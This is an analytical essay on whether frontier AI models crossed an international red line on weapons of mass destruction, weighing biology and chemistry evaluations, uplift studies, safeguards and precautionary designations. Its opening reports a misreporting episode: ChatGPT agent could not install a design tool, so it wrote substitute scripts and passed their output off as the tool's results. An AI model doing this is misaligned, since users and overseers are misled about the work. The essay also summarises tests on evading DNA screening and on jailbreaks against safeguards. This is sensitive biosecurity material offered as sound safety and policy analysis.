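SecureBio's practical tasks also produced mixed results. ChatGPT agent was nearly perfect at a standard DNA design exercise and partly succeeded at a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a specialist design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results, which could easily mislead a novice who relied on it.

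Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours testing the system. They reported that it was better than earlier models at finding obscure publications and could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single exchange.

OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a version without refusals for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to knowledge questions about as good as a specialist's, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

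The seven experts saw the largest gains among people who know more than the novices in OpenAI's threshold. Their findings are therefore more relevant to the Beijing clause, which covers all "actors", than to that threshold.

If "design" in the Beijing clause is read strictly, Signature Science, a national-security contractor, ran the most relevant test. Its experts tried to get help with novel threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found that it summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. None of the conversations reached the Critical level, which is one above High.

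OpenAI did not say which result led to its decision. The "incremental improvement" it cited best fits the protocol test and SecureBio's findings on search, since most of the other scores had barely changed. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish a score that would have put ChatGPT agent safely below the threshold.

### The study with novices

OpenAI also ran a study with people who had no background in biology. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, a vendor recruited contractors with degrees or experience in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent. Each person then took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological agents. In one, they could use search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and in the other, they could also use ChatGPT agent.

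| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| On a toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| On a bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The company then tested whether the gain from using ChatGPT agent exceeded 0.6. A p-value below 0.05 would conventionally have counted as evidence that it did, but the p-values were 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium. In a one-sided test like this, values so close to 1 are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6.

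A smaller effect is still possible. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and combining them in the usual way gives a range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15 for the toxin quiz, and from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11 for the bacterium. Elsewhere in the card, and again in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI cites the study as showing that novices were "unable to gain significant uplift". This overstates the result, because the study was designed to look only for a large effect.

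The participants also used the product with early versions of its safeguards switched on. The High threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards, so the study is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT agent had reached it. The study is better evidence on the Beijing clause, if that clause is read as covering what people can do with the system they actually get. Even then the evidence is limited, because the quizzes lasted an hour and OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use.

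The small effect doesn't contradict the large one in Anthropic's planning trial, which gave people far more time and a model without safeguards.

### GPT-5 scored about the same as o3

The scores alone make a weaker case for the August designation. On OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent still scored highest on protocol troubleshooting, and o3 still scored highest on tacit knowledge. GPT-5's thinking model came first on a new set of 156 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, but it beat o3 by only one percentage point. All the models beat the experts' score on the harder version of the virology test, which Anthropic had also used.

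SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on each model and got these averages:

| Test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 42.0% | Not given | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | Not given |

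GPT-5 and o3 scored within five points of each other on all five tests, and o3 was ahead on three. Oddly, the versions without refusals sometimes did worse than the ordinary ones. On the human pathogens test, GPT-5's score dropped from 53.7% to 42.9% and o3's from 58.3% to 46.0%. Tests on these versions may therefore have underestimated what the models could do.

SecureBio also gave the models longer tasks, all of which the ordinary GPT-5 refused. A version without refusals scored 0.58 against o3's 0.49 on designing DNA fragments that would evade screening, which was its clearest lead. It was slightly behind o3 on a simpler design task, almost level on a long virology task (0.825 against 0.830) and worse at programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22). SecureBio also found the two models broadly similar in manual testing.

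The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5's biological abilities. OpenAI reported the UK institute's findings about the safeguards, but not what either body found about those abilities.

These results give little reason to treat GPT-5 differently from o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High capability. Either o3 needed the same protections, or GPT-5 received them for reasons other than its scores. OpenAI said its reason was organisational readiness, which suggests the second.

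The scores for xAI's Grok 4 suggest that OpenAI was not the only company with such a model. Grok 4 roughly matched OpenAI's models on text-only virology and had the highest score in molecular biology, though it was well behind on World-Class Biology. If o3's level of knowledge puts a model on the cusp, Grok 4 was probably close to that point too. But question sets are only part of the evidence, and SecureBio noted that other leading models trailed OpenAI's on the long virology task.

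### From "cannot rule out" to "can"

The day after ChatGPT agent's release, Fortune ran a headline that was much less cautious than OpenAI's own statement: *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan wrote that the High classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known threats.

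OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, and it announced that it was treating ChatGPT agent as High. Nolan applied that definition to the model and dropped the qualification "treating as". OpenAI's staff had made the mistake easier by describing ChatGPT agent on social media as the first model they had "classified" as High. The article includes the company's caveats further down, but anyone who read only the top would think OpenAI had admitted that its product could help beginners make biological weapons. Such an admission would be strong evidence that somebody had crossed the red line, at least on a broad reading of "design".

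Some of the caveats came from Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, whom Nolan quoted defending the decision. Barak argued that models could now do more than repeat what a search engine could find, and that "the risk is very real". He thought ChatGPT agent could offer advice closer to an expert's if it had no safeguards. He conceded that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but said releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

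Barak's argument does not require certainty that the model was dangerous. Unnecessary safeguards keep some biologists from getting answers to legitimate questions, but missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, so even a fairly small probability of mass deaths is enough to justify the safeguards. The argument supports adding protections but does not establish that the model had the dangerous ability.

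An independent analyst who tracks AI companies' safety claims pointed out that, with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's case for safety depended for the first time on its safeguards working. Until then, the company could argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. The British government's testers had found seven general ways around early versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI patched all seven.

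The same analyst doubted that OpenAI should have waited so long to make the change. He said that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help. GPT-5's results, published a few weeks later, strengthen his complaint.

The biosecurity programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was more positive. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for using the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk", for providing a detailed system card and for using outside testers. Teran also wrote that OpenAI believed there was a *risk* that the system could help novices, an uncertainty that Fortune's headline left out.

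Teran endorsed OpenAI's decision to be cautious but asked how well the protections would resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), how OpenAI would vet the researchers to whom it planned to give a less restricted version, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. These questions all concern whether the safeguards work, which OpenAI's case now depended on.

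### Whether "precautionary" survived

By the summer of 2026 the designation had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, covers a flagship model and two cheaper ones, and says OpenAI was "treating" all three as High in biology and chemistry. In August, OpenAI said it was also "treating" updated versions of two of them as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the model's risk classification in two ways. In the summary of the results, OpenAI wrote that it had determined that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. In the detailed section, it concluded that the evidence meant it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and that further studies of people working in a laboratory "may ultimately change this conclusion". The detailed section is the better guide because it contains the reasoning.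 It indicates that OpenAI was still applying the High classification as a precaution more than a year after ChatGPT agent, although a reader of the summary alone would think OpenAI had made a firm finding.

By then OpenAI was publishing a threshold for each of its four High tests. Astra sometimes refused to answer, so the company also calculated an upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer:

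| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts this as three passes out of four, but the pass on tacit knowledge depends entirely on the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores differ by 16 questions. Astra would have needed to get at least 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold, which is quite possible but was not observed. OpenAI also thinks that this test and the one on unpublished procedures may have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering retiring both.

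The designation depends heavily on where a company sets its thresholds. o3 would also have passed the virology threshold, since it scored 42% on essentially the same kind of question in SecureBio's 2025 tests.

OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical, the level that covers novel threats. It used four tests of whether the model could predict how proteins and viruses behave, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. Three of the tests were new and based on unpublished laboratory data. The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI admitted that they were difficult to set for the new tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

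SecureBio's results for Astra were less reassuring. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5. A version without refusals also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a difficult test of evading DNA screening, although expert reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

OpenAI handled cybersecurity differently. Before Astra's release, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, the kind of language it had long used about biology. In the September card, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had direct evidence from a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. Because testers cannot let volunteers try to make a biological weapon, the evidence in biology will remain indirect, and OpenAI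 may have to keep calling its biology decisions precautionary however capable its models become.

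## The case that the red line was crossed

Some observers object to precautionary designations that can last indefinitely. If a company can always answer "we don't know yet", nobody will ever establish that a model has crossed the line, while the models keep improving.

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, made this complaint most fully in *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 February 2026. The title comes from the film *The Big Lebowski*, in which a bowler draws a gun in a dispute over whether an opponent's foot slid over the line.

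### Capability first, definitions afterwards

Manheim writes that when a dangerous ability arrives, the company releases the model and people start arguing about definitions, when it should already be clear that "we're well over the line". People who talked about red lines had assumed, he says, that everyone would notice the ability and something would change. He goes through several commonly proposed lines, including AI systems that act independently online. These were once a clear "no-no", but companies now sell them, with protections that users can switch off. He also found people debating what counts as self-replication when they should have been asking what to do about it.

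One commenter gave a better example than Manheim's own. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for doing AI research, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five thought it probably could or already did. Anthropic went back to those five, found that they had meant an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as none out of 16. The commenter objected that Anthropic had not also gone back to the other 11. The survey was not about weapons, but it shows how quickly the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold can come to depend on what the threshold means.

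Another commenter offered a less damning explanation for the pattern, arguing that models improve unevenly and in many small steps, and that a model can score very well on a benchmark while being far from posing a serious risk, so nobody should expect a clear line. Manheim replied that models had gained the predicted abilities at every stage and that people had only ever patched the risks afterwards. Both may be right. OpenAI cited the accumulation of small gains when it designated ChatGPT agent, and a series of models can cross a line even if no single release does, which makes it hard to identify any one release in 2025 as the moment it happened.

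Manheim doesn't try to name that moment for biology. His claim that novice uplift is "long past" is about chemical weapons. On biology he grants that there is "no clean, public measurement" of when a model crossed the threshold, that the public tests are mostly proxies, and that "perhaps we're not there yet". He gives the fullest statement of the view that AI is already over the red lines, but he doesn't claim this for biological weapons. One reader asked whether anyone had tried giving a graduate student from outside biomedicine an unrestricted model and a month or two to complete a harmless laboratory project.

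*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about biology. It reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, and that later testing found it already had. The paper concludes that even specialists consistently underestimate progress in their own fields, which may leave too little time to prepare. This is a measured example of the pattern Manheim describes, but the forecast concerned troubleshooting rather than making weapons. The paper also reports that, as of late 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in the risk of biological weapons from AI beyond that from existing sources of information.

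The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons "for both novices and experts". This finding is closer to the Beijing clause than either company's threshold is, because it includes experts. The report also warned that it was becoming harder to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models, about four months before Anthropic said much the same about an actual model. But lowering "some barriers" may not amount to a substantial increase in ability. The report called the real-world impact unclear, partly because key evidence is confidential and the relevant tests are often illegal.

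Very few people accuse anyone of breaching the IDAIS clause itself. Manheim never mentions it. He takes his red lines from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for enforceable limits by the end of 2026, and from another LessWrong post, von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), which asks where the limits should be but doesn't set any. An argument that Anthropic or OpenAI crossed the scientists' own line therefore has to rest on the Beijing text.

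### The argument from the burden of proof

The easiest way to build it is to combine the sentence in which IDAIS put the onus on developers with what the companies said about their own models. The resulting argument needs no evidence of uplift:

1. Under the Beijing statement, developers have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines.
2. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their models would significantly help novices make biological weapons.
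3. A developer that cannot rule this out has not given a convincing demonstration.
4. A developer that releases a model without a convincing demonstration breaches the statement.
5. So Anthropic and OpenAI breached the statement when they released the models, even if the models gave nobody any uplift.

The argument is appealing partly because the companies supplied its second premise themselves. In a later account of the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education. The argument is also consistent with the reasoning behind red lines. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the head of Concordia AI cited the precautionary principle in calling for international red lines, because the stakes were so high and the technology's future so uncertain.

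The second premise fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that its models could help a novice cause severe harm, which could also be true of a perfectly safe model. The stronger evidence against OpenAI is that it also described its models as "on the cusp" of the threshold and treated them as High.

The third premise has a bigger problem. The companies' doubts were about known weapons, and both had test results suggesting that their models gave little help with new ones. If "design" is read strictly, both could claim to have met the burden, at least to their own satisfaction. The argument works only if "design" also covers helping someone produce or acquire a weapon.

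Under the fourth premise, failing to prove compliance is a breach, which is sometimes true. Driving an uninspected car is illegal even if its brakes are perfect, but only because the law requires inspection before driving. The Beijing statement doesn't clearly make proof a condition of release. Its sentence about the onus is not among the red lines, and it describes where the onus "should" lie under rules that governments had not yet written.

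The earlier Oxford statement gives the argument more support. In the text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the signatories wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", before deployment and during the training of the most advanced models, that their systems would not cross red lines. The Chinese version is stricter than the English one and makes proof a condition, since developers must prove this to regulators to obtain their approval. But the Oxford signatories had not yet specified any red lines, and in 2025 the United States had no regulator with the power to approve or reject a model.

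The companies could also argue that nobody had told them what to prove, since by May 2025 there was still no agreed measure of a substantial increase in the ability to design weapons. A critic can answer that a developer who doesn't know where the line is should wait. If the burden of proof is on developers, the critic has the stronger argument, because that burden is meant to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear.

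A better reply for developers is to accept the burden of proof and try to meet it with a safety case that rests on safeguards. In the text that Noema printed, the Venice signatories asked for a case showing a "low probability of harm", not for proof that the model is harmless without safeguards. By this standard, "we cannot rule it out" is an admission about the model without safeguards, and the developer can still try to show that the model is safe with them.

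Von Wendt also put the burden of proof on builders in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, but he wanted them to prove that their control measures were "fail-safe", a much higher standard than a low probability of harm. Even if the safeguards worked, Anthropic and OpenAI did not get the independent approval that the Venice signatories had suggested. They invited outsiders to test their models, but their own executives decided that the protections were good enough.

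The argument also applies to many other companies. A developer that runs few tests and admits nothing has demonstrated even less than Anthropic did. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored close to GPT-5 on several biology tests, so their developers should have made the same demonstration. Someone who accepts the argument can conclude that the whole industry fell short, but singling out the two companies because they published their doubts would be unfair and would give other developers a reason to keep quiet.

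On the broad reading of "design", the argument supports a charge that the companies released models without the independent assurance the scientists had asked for. It can't support the more serious charge, that the models substantially increased anyone's ability to design weapons, because it doesn't use any evidence about what people did with the models.

### The missing chemical tests

Manheim's second argument is that the companies promised limits on a whole class of weapons and then concentrated on one kind. He writes that CBRN has four letters and that companies "need to stop ignoring the first one", which stands for chemical. Anthropic says it focuses mainly on "biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical risks, but in the launch statement Manheim quotes, it discusses only whether its models could help a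 novice "create severe biological harm".

The companies have a sensible reason for putting biology first, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack. But the Beijing clause mentions the chemical weapons convention alongside the biological one and has no exemption for weapons that kill fewer people. A model that substantially helped people design chemical weapons would cross the red line, whatever its results on the biology tests.

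Manheim exaggerates when he writes that the companies "aren't even pretending chemical weapons count". Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures prevent help with certain tasks related to all four kinds of weapon. It was therefore guarding against a chemical danger it had hardly measured, since it had run no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4.

His claim that chemical uplift to novices is "long past" has a similar weakness, because he cites no trial or test score for it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides some evidence. In its evaluation, most models exceeded the threshold for knowledge of chemical hazards and had inadequate safeguards, which suggests that current models may need more protections specific to chemistry. But these results cover what models know and refuse, and don't show how much better a person does with a model's help.

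The post's readers argued over whether a novice could make chemical weapons. One sceptic said that no AI system could replace restricted materials, expensive equipment and the practical skill needed to survive the work. The sceptic added that chemists had discovered all the useful agents by the 1980s, and called the extra threat from AI "basically negligible".

A defender of the post called this "bullshit", arguing that even a very small terrorist group could afford the equipment and that an older OpenAI model had already been moderately good at some of the relevant chemistry. The defender expected that current models could guide a novice if someone got around their refusals, and cited a 2022 machine learning paper as proof that chemists had not discovered everything.

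The sceptic answered that a small budget buys a small quantity, enough for an assassination at most, and that mass killing requires industrial production. The sceptic cited Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent about $30 million on a plant in the early 1990s. The plant still leaked and injured technicians, and an analyst later said the cult had a lot of book learning but "virtually nothing in the way of technical skill". The sceptic also thought the model in the 2022 paper had mostly rediscovered known weapons and that its other suggestions were probably impractical.

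The Aum Shinrikyo case is the best evidence either side offered, and it supports the sceptic's view that written knowledge is not enough. It is not very reassuring, though, because the cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite its incompetence. It also does not settle whether an adviser that answers questions at every step could make up for some of the skill the cult lacked. Both sides cited private conversations with unnamed experts, which readers cannot check. Only the dispute over the 2022 paper was about design in the strict sense, and that paper concerned a specialised chemistry model, not a chatbot.

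### Whether an ignored line is worse than none

Manheim had credited Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes and makes videos about AI risk, with listing the red lines that no one should ever cross. Von Wendt joined the discussion and said he was honoured but had not meant to define any specific lines. In his 2022 post, he listed properties that might make an AI system dangerous, such as the breadth of its abilities and its computing power, but did not mention helping people build weapons. He deliberately left out internet access because he thought a system that would be dangerous online should count as dangerous offline too.

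Von Wendt and Manheim mainly disagreed about whether to keep drawing lines that companies ignore. Von Wendt thought that past failures were a reason to work harder on defining red lines and agreeing on them. He argued that nobody concludes from a murder that criminal law is unnecessary. Manheim replied that he supports red lines only if they have "force behind them", and that each one people draw and then ignore weakens the rest. He compared the current approach to an old joke in which a reservoir's managers move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down five feet whenever the water gets too low. He feared that if an AI-enabled chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see it as just another crossed line.

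Anthropic changed its own policy just over two weeks later. According to a CNN report that Currier (2026) reposted, the company loosened its core safety principle in response to competition and adopted a nonbinding framework that "can and will change". This fits Manheim's joke well, although Anthropic changed its own policy and not the Beijing clause, which remains the same and has no one to enforce it.

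Von Wendt agreed that people most needed enforcement, and that they could stop reacting if too many red lines were ignored. But he thought he and Manheim might mean different things by a red line. For him it is a rule about what people may do, such as a limit on the computing power used in training or a requirement to run certain safety tests. A developer crosses it by releasing a model that violates a defined safety specification, whether or not a disaster follows.

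Von Wendt's definition helps the case against the companies because a breach can be found before any attack occurs. The weakest part of the case is that the Beijing signatories never wrote a specification, so by the same definition there was no finished line for Anthropic or OpenAI to cross in 2025.

Manheim has given up on advance warnings. He wants governments to be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down if they later decide it is necessary. Governments could prepare for this without first agreeing on whether any model has crossed a line.

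## The case that it was not crossed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced in 2025 that a model had given novices the ability to make a biological weapon. Both companies said they could not be sure. The simplest defence of the releases is that being unsure whether a model gives novices this ability is different from finding that it does.

### A precaution is not a finding

Jared Kaplan most clearly stated the difference between a known risk and one that can't be ruled out in a May 2025 interview with TIME, where he also said that making a dangerous virus "might be possible". "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, as quoted by Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but he added that Claude Opus 4 was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule the risk out. The risk was that the model might help a "novice terrorist,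 someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon than he could have otherwise. When the company was unsure about this, it wanted to "bias towards caution".

A company that adds protections because it cannot rule out a danger has not established that the danger exists. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with the model, describes the possibility that AI could help individuals make and use biological weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

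Some specialists think people too readily treat possible threats as actual ones. Arnold and Mauroni, who have had long careers in American arms control and chemical and biological defence, complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines while Russia uses a real chemical weapon in Ukraine. They grant that the fears about AI "may be valid", but want a proper threat assessment before those fears take priority over existing threats. Their argument is about government priorities, though, and a company can reasonably add filters to a chatbot on weaker evidence than a government would need to reorganise its defences.

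The best outside check on the companies' evidence from that time is Ho and Berg's review, published three weeks after the release of Opus 4. They looked at the biological tests of eight developers. As far as the reviewers knew, four of these (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no information about whether they had run any. Among the others, the most common kind of test was a computer-marked set of closed questions. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

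Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public question sets, but Ho and Berg doubted that this meant much. In one set, a model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, which is an odd measure of danger because the correct procedures are public. They thought SecureBio's virology test was much more informative because it targets practical knowledge, but were still sceptical about inferring uplift from questions of this kind. They had to take the developers' word for the results of the unpublished tests.

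They concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because most of the tests could rule out the danger if a model scored poorly but could not confirm it if a model scored well, and Opus 4 scored too well to rule it out.

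The best objection to this argument is that there may be no finding because nobody has run a test that could produce one. Ho and Berg themselves attribute the lack of strong evidence largely to how little the tests can reveal. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that testing was falling behind model development, widening the gap between what anyone could demonstrate about a system and what it could do in practice. Developers also have a reason not to test too thoroughly, because a worrying result brings them extra work and restrictions.

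Some of the evidence suggested that the line might have been crossed. Kaplan told Perrigo that people in Anthropic's trials had performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Because the designations were precautions rather than findings, they were not admissions that the models had crossed the red line. But this doesn't show that the models were below it, and the Beijing statement puts the burden of proving that on the developers.

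### The designations as early warnings

A more ambitious defence is that the designations were what the scientists had asked for. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" and OpenAI's "on the cusp" nearly paraphrase the Venice statement's early-warning threshold, the level at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing" a red line. The signatories wanted stronger assurance above that level, not an automatic ban on release.

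On this reading, the events of 2025 were a success. Two companies noticed that their models were approaching a dangerous level, said so in public and added protections before release. Anthropic argues that its policy gives it a commercial reason to add protections in time, because otherwise it would have to hold models back and lose customers. Teran wanted other developers to copy OpenAI's caution. The concern also extended beyond these two companies. Ho and Berg note that Google DeepMind's first threshold for such weapons describes roughly the same ability as CBRN-3 and High.

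The objection is that the companies took only some of the steps called for in the Venice statement once the warning came. Besides the quantitative safety case and the suggestion of independent approval, IDAIS wanted governments to require pre-release audits by third parties with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.

| What the Venice statement describes | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
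|---|---|---|
| Safety case before deployment | A report arguing that the safeguards met the company's own standard | Sections of the system cards explaining how the safeguards should prevent misuse |
| Quantitative analysis | Test results for some safeguards, but a "largely qualitative" standard | Test results for some safeguards |
| Independent audit | Tests by invited outsiders | Tests by invited outsiders |
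| Independent approval, if a state requires it | None; executives decided | None; executives decided |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes |

The biggest shortfall is in the second row. Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons. It therefore read its policy as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that one could read the policy more strictly, for instance as requiring protection against every path, but thought this would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

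That is a sensible goal for an engineering team, and Anthropic was open about its limits, but it is much less than the Venice signatories asked for. If Anthropic was right that nobody could do the calculation, a strict reader of the Venice statement would conclude that the company should have waited until somebody could. The protections were also narrower than the Beijing clause, because Anthropic at first built its new real-time filters to block only help with biological weapons.

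OpenAI's case had a different gap, in its account of security. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on *AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, called the system card's only paragraph on security "vacuous". It said the paragraph left unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to have met its own High standard for protecting the model from theft. That makes it hard to have high confidence in the case, since a thief could remove the safeguards on which the rest of the argument depends.

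Both companies did get help from governments. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, though OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's testing with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. These tests were useful, but a government tester invited by a company cannot stop a release. Perrigo noted that Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying with its policy, and that the only outside penalty for breaking the policy is damage to its reputation.

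The first half of the Venice scheme worked in 2025, but most of the second half was missing. Governments share the blame, because the signatories had asked them to set up the audits.

A further difficulty for the early-warning reading is that the threshold may not come before the red line. Anthropic described ASL-3 to TIME as suitable for a system that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy these weapons. The Beijing signatories had used the same phrase. If their clause covers obtaining and producing weapons, a model that reaches CBRN-3 has already crossed the red line, at least without its safeguards, and the threshold gives no advance warning. The defence is much stronger if the clause covers only help with weapon design in the strict sense, which would put the red line further away.

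### Designing a weapon and copying one

The strict reading of "design" resembles a distinction that biosecurity specialists had been making for years for their own reasons. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* traces that distinction to 2023. Language models "raise the floor" by making existing knowledge available to novices, while specialised biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes between diffusion and amplification risks in much the same way.

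Most of the tests behind the 2025 designations measured whether a model could help someone reproduce a known agent. The few that dealt with new threats, such as Anthropic's tests for CBRN-4 and Signature Science's test of ChatGPT agent, found that the models gave little help. On the strict reading of the red line, the companies therefore had reasonable evidence that they had not crossed it.

Other AI systems have come closer to design. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that scientists had used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses worked in the laboratory, and the most unusual one differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. Some also outperformed the best natural viruses of their kind. These viruses are not weapons and do not infect people. But the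 Beijing clause covers all AI systems, so anyone who reads "design" strictly probably has more reason to worry about such tools than about chatbots.

There are two good objections. The first, a practical one, is that the floor and the ceiling are getting harder to tell apart. GovAI cites evidence that language-model agents can now operate biological models, which could give people access to design tools they don't know how to use. Those tools are now hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Moulange expects that within a few years people will ask an agent to run the right tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

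In July 2025 this was still mostly a prediction, and in SecureBio's tests ChatGPT agent had failed even to install a specialist design tool. The objection therefore weakens future uses of the "design" defence more than its use for the 2025 models.

The other objection is that the strict reading, though closer to the clause's wording, fits the scientists' purpose much less well than the broad one. An old disease can kill as many people as a new one, and it would be strange to forbid AI from helping to invent a plague while allowing it to help someone copy one. The clause's heading and the organisers' paraphrase both suggest that the signatories didn't intend that distinction.

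"Weapons of mass destruction" raises a similar problem. Arnold and Mauroni call the phrase a "floating signifier", a term that people use to mean whatever suits them, and cite the recent American decision to classify fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block all of them. Under a wide enough definition, a model could cross the line by helping with a weapon that Anthropic had deliberately left out of its main protections.

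### Materials, facilities and skill

Even on the broad reading, the companies have a defence. A model substantially increases someone's ability to make a weapon only if it removes an important obstacle, and many specialists think the important obstacles are physical. They point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the most developed version of this case. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that experts have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained people make such weapons. Her main counterexample is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists designed it at an institute in Russia and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory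 in Kazakhstan, whose staff still needed five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

She argues that tacit knowledge is more than laboratory tips that a chatbot could pass on. Some of it is personal, and people may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is part of how an organisation works. A novice with an AI adviser has none of this knowledge and lacks the background to notice when the adviser is wrong. She also argues that an agent designed by a person or a machine "is not a weapon", because it still has to survive several stages of processing, testing and delivery that require different skills.

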